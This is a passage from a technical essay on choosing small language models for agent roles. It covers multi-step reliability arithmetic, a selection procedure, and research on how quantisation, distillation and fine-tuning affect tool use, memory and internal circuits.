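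### How many facts does an answer need?

If a task requires every step to be right and the steps are independent, its success rate is p^k, where p is the success rate per step and k is the number of steps. This is the same rule that exact match follows. A smooth improvement in p can therefore take a model from useless to useful over a small range of sizes. Changing the metric would make the curve smoother, but a task with one wrong step, such as a refund sent to the wrong account, would still have failed.

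Suppose an answer needs several facts from an agent's memory, and the model stores each one independently at the rates Mao and colleagues measured for Qwen-3.

| Model | One fact | Two facts | Three facts | Five facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 54% | 29% | 16% | 5% |
| 4B | 84% | 70% | 59% | 41% |
| 8B | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 14B | 92% | 85% | 78% | 67% |

The 4B model meets a 70% target when answers need one or two facts. When they need three, the smallest model that meets it is the 8B, and when they need five, none of the four models does.

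Independence is a strong assumption, because a long or confusing conversation may make a model miss several facts at once. Without independence, the chance of storing all three facts can be anywhere from 3p − 2 (or zero, if that is negative) to p. It is 3p − 2 if the model never misses more than one fact, and p if it always stores all three or none.

| Model | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
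|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0% | 16% | 54% |
| 4B | 51% | 59% | 84% |
| 8B | 70% | 73% | 90% |

If the target is 60%, the 0.6B model fails and the 8B model passes, however the errors are related. The 4B model could pass or fail depending on that relationship, so a developer would have to test it on complete cases with three facts. Multiplying the rates for single facts isn't enough, because it assumes the errors are independent.

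Clustered errors can also be easier to work around. If the 4B model stored 95% of facts in four fifths of conversations and 39% in the rest, its average would still be 83.8%, but it would store all three facts in 70% of conversations overall and in 86% of the easier ones. The small model would then be adequate for most of the work if the agent could recognise the hard conversations and send them elsewhere.

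The choice also depends on how much a failure costs. If the errors are independent, moving from 4B to 8B reduces failures by 14 percentage points, so the larger model is worth using when a failure costs more than about seven times the extra running cost per task. If the models store all the facts or none, the reduction is only 6 points, and the threshold rises to about 16 times.

All of this covers only storage. In Mao and colleagues' full system, the share of correct answers rose by only 1.2 percentage points between 4B and 8B, although storage improved by 6.2 points. A developer who switched to the larger model to improve extraction would have gained little until another step, such as the search or the final answer, also improved.

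### A procedure for choosing

1. **Divide the role into operations.** If a version of the agent already runs on a large model, Belcak and colleagues suggest logging its model calls, removing personal data and grouping similar calls. As a rule of thumb, they say that 10,000 to 100,000 logged examples are enough to fine-tune a small model. Any operation that ordinary software can do doesn't need a language model at all.

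2. **Test each operation separately.** Each test should start from correct inputs. For example, a test of Read should use a store that contains the right facts. The developer should then test the whole agent, because in practice each operation also receives the mistakes of earlier ones.

3. **Set a reliability target and use the lower confidence bound.** If three independent operations all have to succeed and the target for the whole is 90%, each needs a success rate of about 96.5%. A small test can't establish that. For the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to reach even 80%, a model has to pass about 88 of 100 cases. To reach 96.5%, it needs more than 100 passes without a failure. These should be different cases, not repeats of a few tasks.

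4. **Test sizes on both sides of the suspected threshold.** If a 4B model passes, the next size down may pass too, and if it fails, the next size up may still not be enough. It is also worth testing a second model family at the same size, because training often matters more than parameter count.

5. **Constrain the outputs.** Software can restrict a model's choices as it writes, so that it can name only tools that exist. This prevents invalid commands, but not valid commands that are wrong. If a wrong command would do serious damage, the developer can remove it from the options, as Mem0 did with deletion.

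6. **Route hard cases to a larger model or a person.** Small models tend to overestimate their chances, so the decision should rest on something outside the model, such as a failed check or an action that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent sends every task to Ministral 8B first and passes a fifth of them on to GPT-5. At the prices above, the average cost is about $0.0045 per task, less than a quarter of the cost of using GPT-5 for everything. But a failure that the check misses never reaches the larger model. The larger model also has to be good enough itself. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend reserving frontier models for long planning, yet GPT-5 passed only 10% of those tasks.

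7. **Log failures by operation.** If the agent records the input and output of every call and the contents of its memory at the time, a developer can see whether a missing fact was absent from the start, overwritten later or ignored in the answer. The developer can then add such cases to the tests and repeat them whenever the model, the prompt or the list of tools changes.

Wang and Brorsson found that teams of small models added coordination overhead for limited gains, so a developer should try routing with ordinary code before adding another small model.

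### Quantisation

The model in a finished product often differs from the one researchers tested, because developers alter it to save money. The most common change is quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. An 8B model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. A developer with limited memory may therefore have to choose between an 8B model at 4 bits and a 4B model at 8 bits.

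On ordinary benchmarks, 8-bit models usually do about as well as the originals. In *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested nine models of 0.5B to 8B parameters on 22 tasks and found almost no loss at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the simplest method caused clear damage, but adjusting the rounding separately for each group of 128 parameters repaired much of it. In Qwen-3, this recovered 77% of the loss at 8B, 67% at 1.7B and only 33% at 0.6B. The 0.6B figure is uncertain because it is close to the measurement noise.

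For agents, a stable score can hide a large increase in errors. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six models on τ²-Bench's simulated customer service conversations and found no significant change in any final score at 4 bits. But in the telecom conversations, Gemma-4 31B called tools outside its list about twice as often:

| Gemma-4 31B, telecom | 16-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit with repair prompt |
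|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to tools outside the list | 19.5% | 38.3% | 2.9% |
| Failed calls per conversation | 1.45 | 3.64 | 0.21 |
| Conversations ended by too many errors (of 456) | 5 | 46 | 0 |
| Final score | 66.7% | 65.4% | 71.3% |

The score hardly changed because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, so the model could usually recover. Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores as if only two failed calls were allowed, and the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit models grew from 1.3 to 16.7 percentage points. They did not rerun the conversations under the stricter limit, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, for an agent that gets only one attempt at an action, the error rate matters more than the score.

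The 4-bit model made almost no new kinds of mistake. Of its 1,646 calls to unavailable tools, only three named a tool that the 16-bit model had never wrongly called. Nearly all the names belonged to real tools that only the customer could use, such as one for switching on airplane mode. Jang and colleagues suggest that new kinds of mistake were rare because quantisation slightly disturbs the scores of possible next tokens, which changes the output only when two options are nearly tied. They didn't record these scores, so they couldn't test this directly.

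It helps to measure each type of error before quantising, because errors that are already common are more likely to increase, though they don't always. A repair prompt that gave the agent the list of tools again after a failed call nearly eliminated calls to unavailable tools. Qwen-3.5 9B, the only model below 10B parameters in the study, rarely made such calls at either precision, so the study gives no direct evidence that quantisation harms small models more than large ones.

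A benchmark can also miss damage to tool use if models rarely need the tools. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested quantised coding agents, including a version of Mistral's Devstral-Small that broke the required format in 69% of its tool calls. That version solved about as many problems as the original, but 17 of its 21 solutions used no tools.

Whether the 8-bit or 4-bit version of a model does better can depend on the test. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B recover from temporary tool failures. Across five prompts, 8-bit Qwen ranged from 50 percentage points worse than 4-bit Qwen to 35 points better. With one prompt, 8-bit Llama led 4-bit Llama by 28.3 points, but it trailed by 15 points when Hu rescored the same outputs with stricter format rules. A developer therefore has to test with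 the prompt and the output-reading software that the agent will use.

Two models with similar scores may fail in different ways and need different fixes. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) describes an 11B model that had to average certain sensor readings without tools. It solved one of ten cases at 8 bits and none at 4 bits. At 8 bits it usually averaged the wrong readings, while at 4 bits it refused the task, often until it ran out of steps.

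The most worrying result for agents with memory comes from *Compress and Forget* (2026), which tested models on values that had changed several times. When quantised to 4 bits, the models more often answered with an outdated value. Two of the three also showed a significant effect at 8 bits. A developer who quantises a model for a memory system that keeps outdated facts, as Mem0's new version does, should therefore test the quantised model on facts that have changed.

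### Distillation

Developers also make small models by distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 small with its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2.

On the greater-than task, where the model has to complete a year with a later one, accuracy fell only from 94.0% in the teacher to 87.3% in the student. The teacher compared the years with a head in layer 9, and the student had a head in layer 4 with nearly the same attention pattern. But on sentences like the one about Mary and John, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 35.2%. This is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the student usually preferred the wrong name. None of its heads performed the function of the teacher's name-mover heads.

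Distillation may not be why the student fails at name-tracking. Pythia-70M also has six layers, and it failed without being distilled. Training a six-layer model normally on the same data would give a fairer comparison. Either way, the student still writes fluent text, so a developer would not notice the lost ability without testing for it.

Students may also have fewer backup components. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) gave the same pair of models sequences of numbers to continue. Ablating the main head for detecting the numbers reduced the teacher's preference for the right answer by 33% and the student's by 88%. Ablation also did more damage to a 4B student of Llama-3.1 8B than to its teacher. Haskins and Adams suspect that such students handle unusual inputs less well. This is plausible but needs a separate test, because removing a head is very different from changing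 the input.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a small model much better at its role but worse at other tasks. Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) show both effects in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*. They trained Gemma-4 E4B and Qwen-3 4B on about 1,700 examples of planning with a fixed set of 23 industrial tools, so that the prompt would not have to describe the tools. This shortened the prompt from about 2,400 tokens to 128.

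On 30 new requests, the trained models chose tools better without the descriptions than the original Gemma did with them. On a score that combines precision and recall, the trained Gemma got 0.64 and the trained Qwen-3 got 0.61, compared with 0.47 for the original Gemma. But on 100 general multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 84% to 67% for Gemma and from 75% to 46% for Qwen-3.

Whether that loss matters depends on the role. A model that only plans tool calls may not need general knowledge, but one that also answers users' questions probably does. Because this fine-tuning method trains a small set of added parameters, a developer could load them only for the planning calls. The developer would still have to retrain them whenever the set of tools changed.

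Fine-tuning seems to reconnect a model's existing components more than it recruits new ones. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1.4B on arithmetic and similar tasks, and the connections in its circuits changed at two to three times the rate of the components. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Qwen and a Llama model. The two versions shared about 65% of the strongest connections in the circuit through which a number in the prompt influences the model's estimate. A circuit found in a base model is therefore only a rough guide to the version a developer will deploy.

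### What circuit evidence adds to testing

Finding a circuit for a task doesn't show that a model is good at it. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested Pythia-1.4B on five tasks, and it did badly at all of them before fine-tuning. Yet they found circuits that reproduced at least 77% of its behaviour, about as faithfully as the circuits they found after fine-tuning. A faithful circuit can explain how a model gets the wrong answer. A model can also have some ability without a detected circuit for it, as when Qwen-3 0.6B stored more than half of the right facts.

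Circuit measurements have also been unreliable for predicting the effects of compression. Hu and Ramachandran found a modest correlation (0.38) between how much quantisation changed the activity of a task's attention heads and how much accuracy the model lost on that task, but it fell to 0.05 once they accounted for the model and the type of task. Restoring precision only in the layers that mattered most to the computation usually recovered little of the lost accuracy.

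*CircuitKIT* (2026) compared nine ways of choosing which of a model's components to keep at higher precision. Choices that scored well in ablation tests preserved more of the model's performance, but activation patching scores did not clearly predict how much was preserved. The ablation result is tentative because it is based on only nine methods.

Circuit evidence can help a developer decide what to test or try next. For example, the planning features in Qwen-3 4B and 8B are a reason to try a different prompt or fine-tuning before paying for a larger model. Gong and colleagues found that a single verb could determine whether the model called a tool, so a developer could take requests that should lead to a tool call, change the verbs, and check whether the model still makes the call.

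Circuits can also help locate a failure after it happens, though Mao and colleagues' method was only slightly more accurate than a language model reading the logs. Haskins and Adams propose using internal similarity to the teacher model to choose between student models with similar test scores. This is sensible, but they don't show that the more similar student fails less often once deployed.

None of these studies shows that a missing circuit predicts failures in deployment better than ordinary testing does. Researchers could check this by taking several models with equal test scores, examining their circuits and predicting which will fail on new kinds of input. Li and Webb's pattern task comes closest, since some of their models scored well on familiar data but failed when the tokens changed roles. But a simple test with the roles reversed exposed this problem without access to the models'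 internals.
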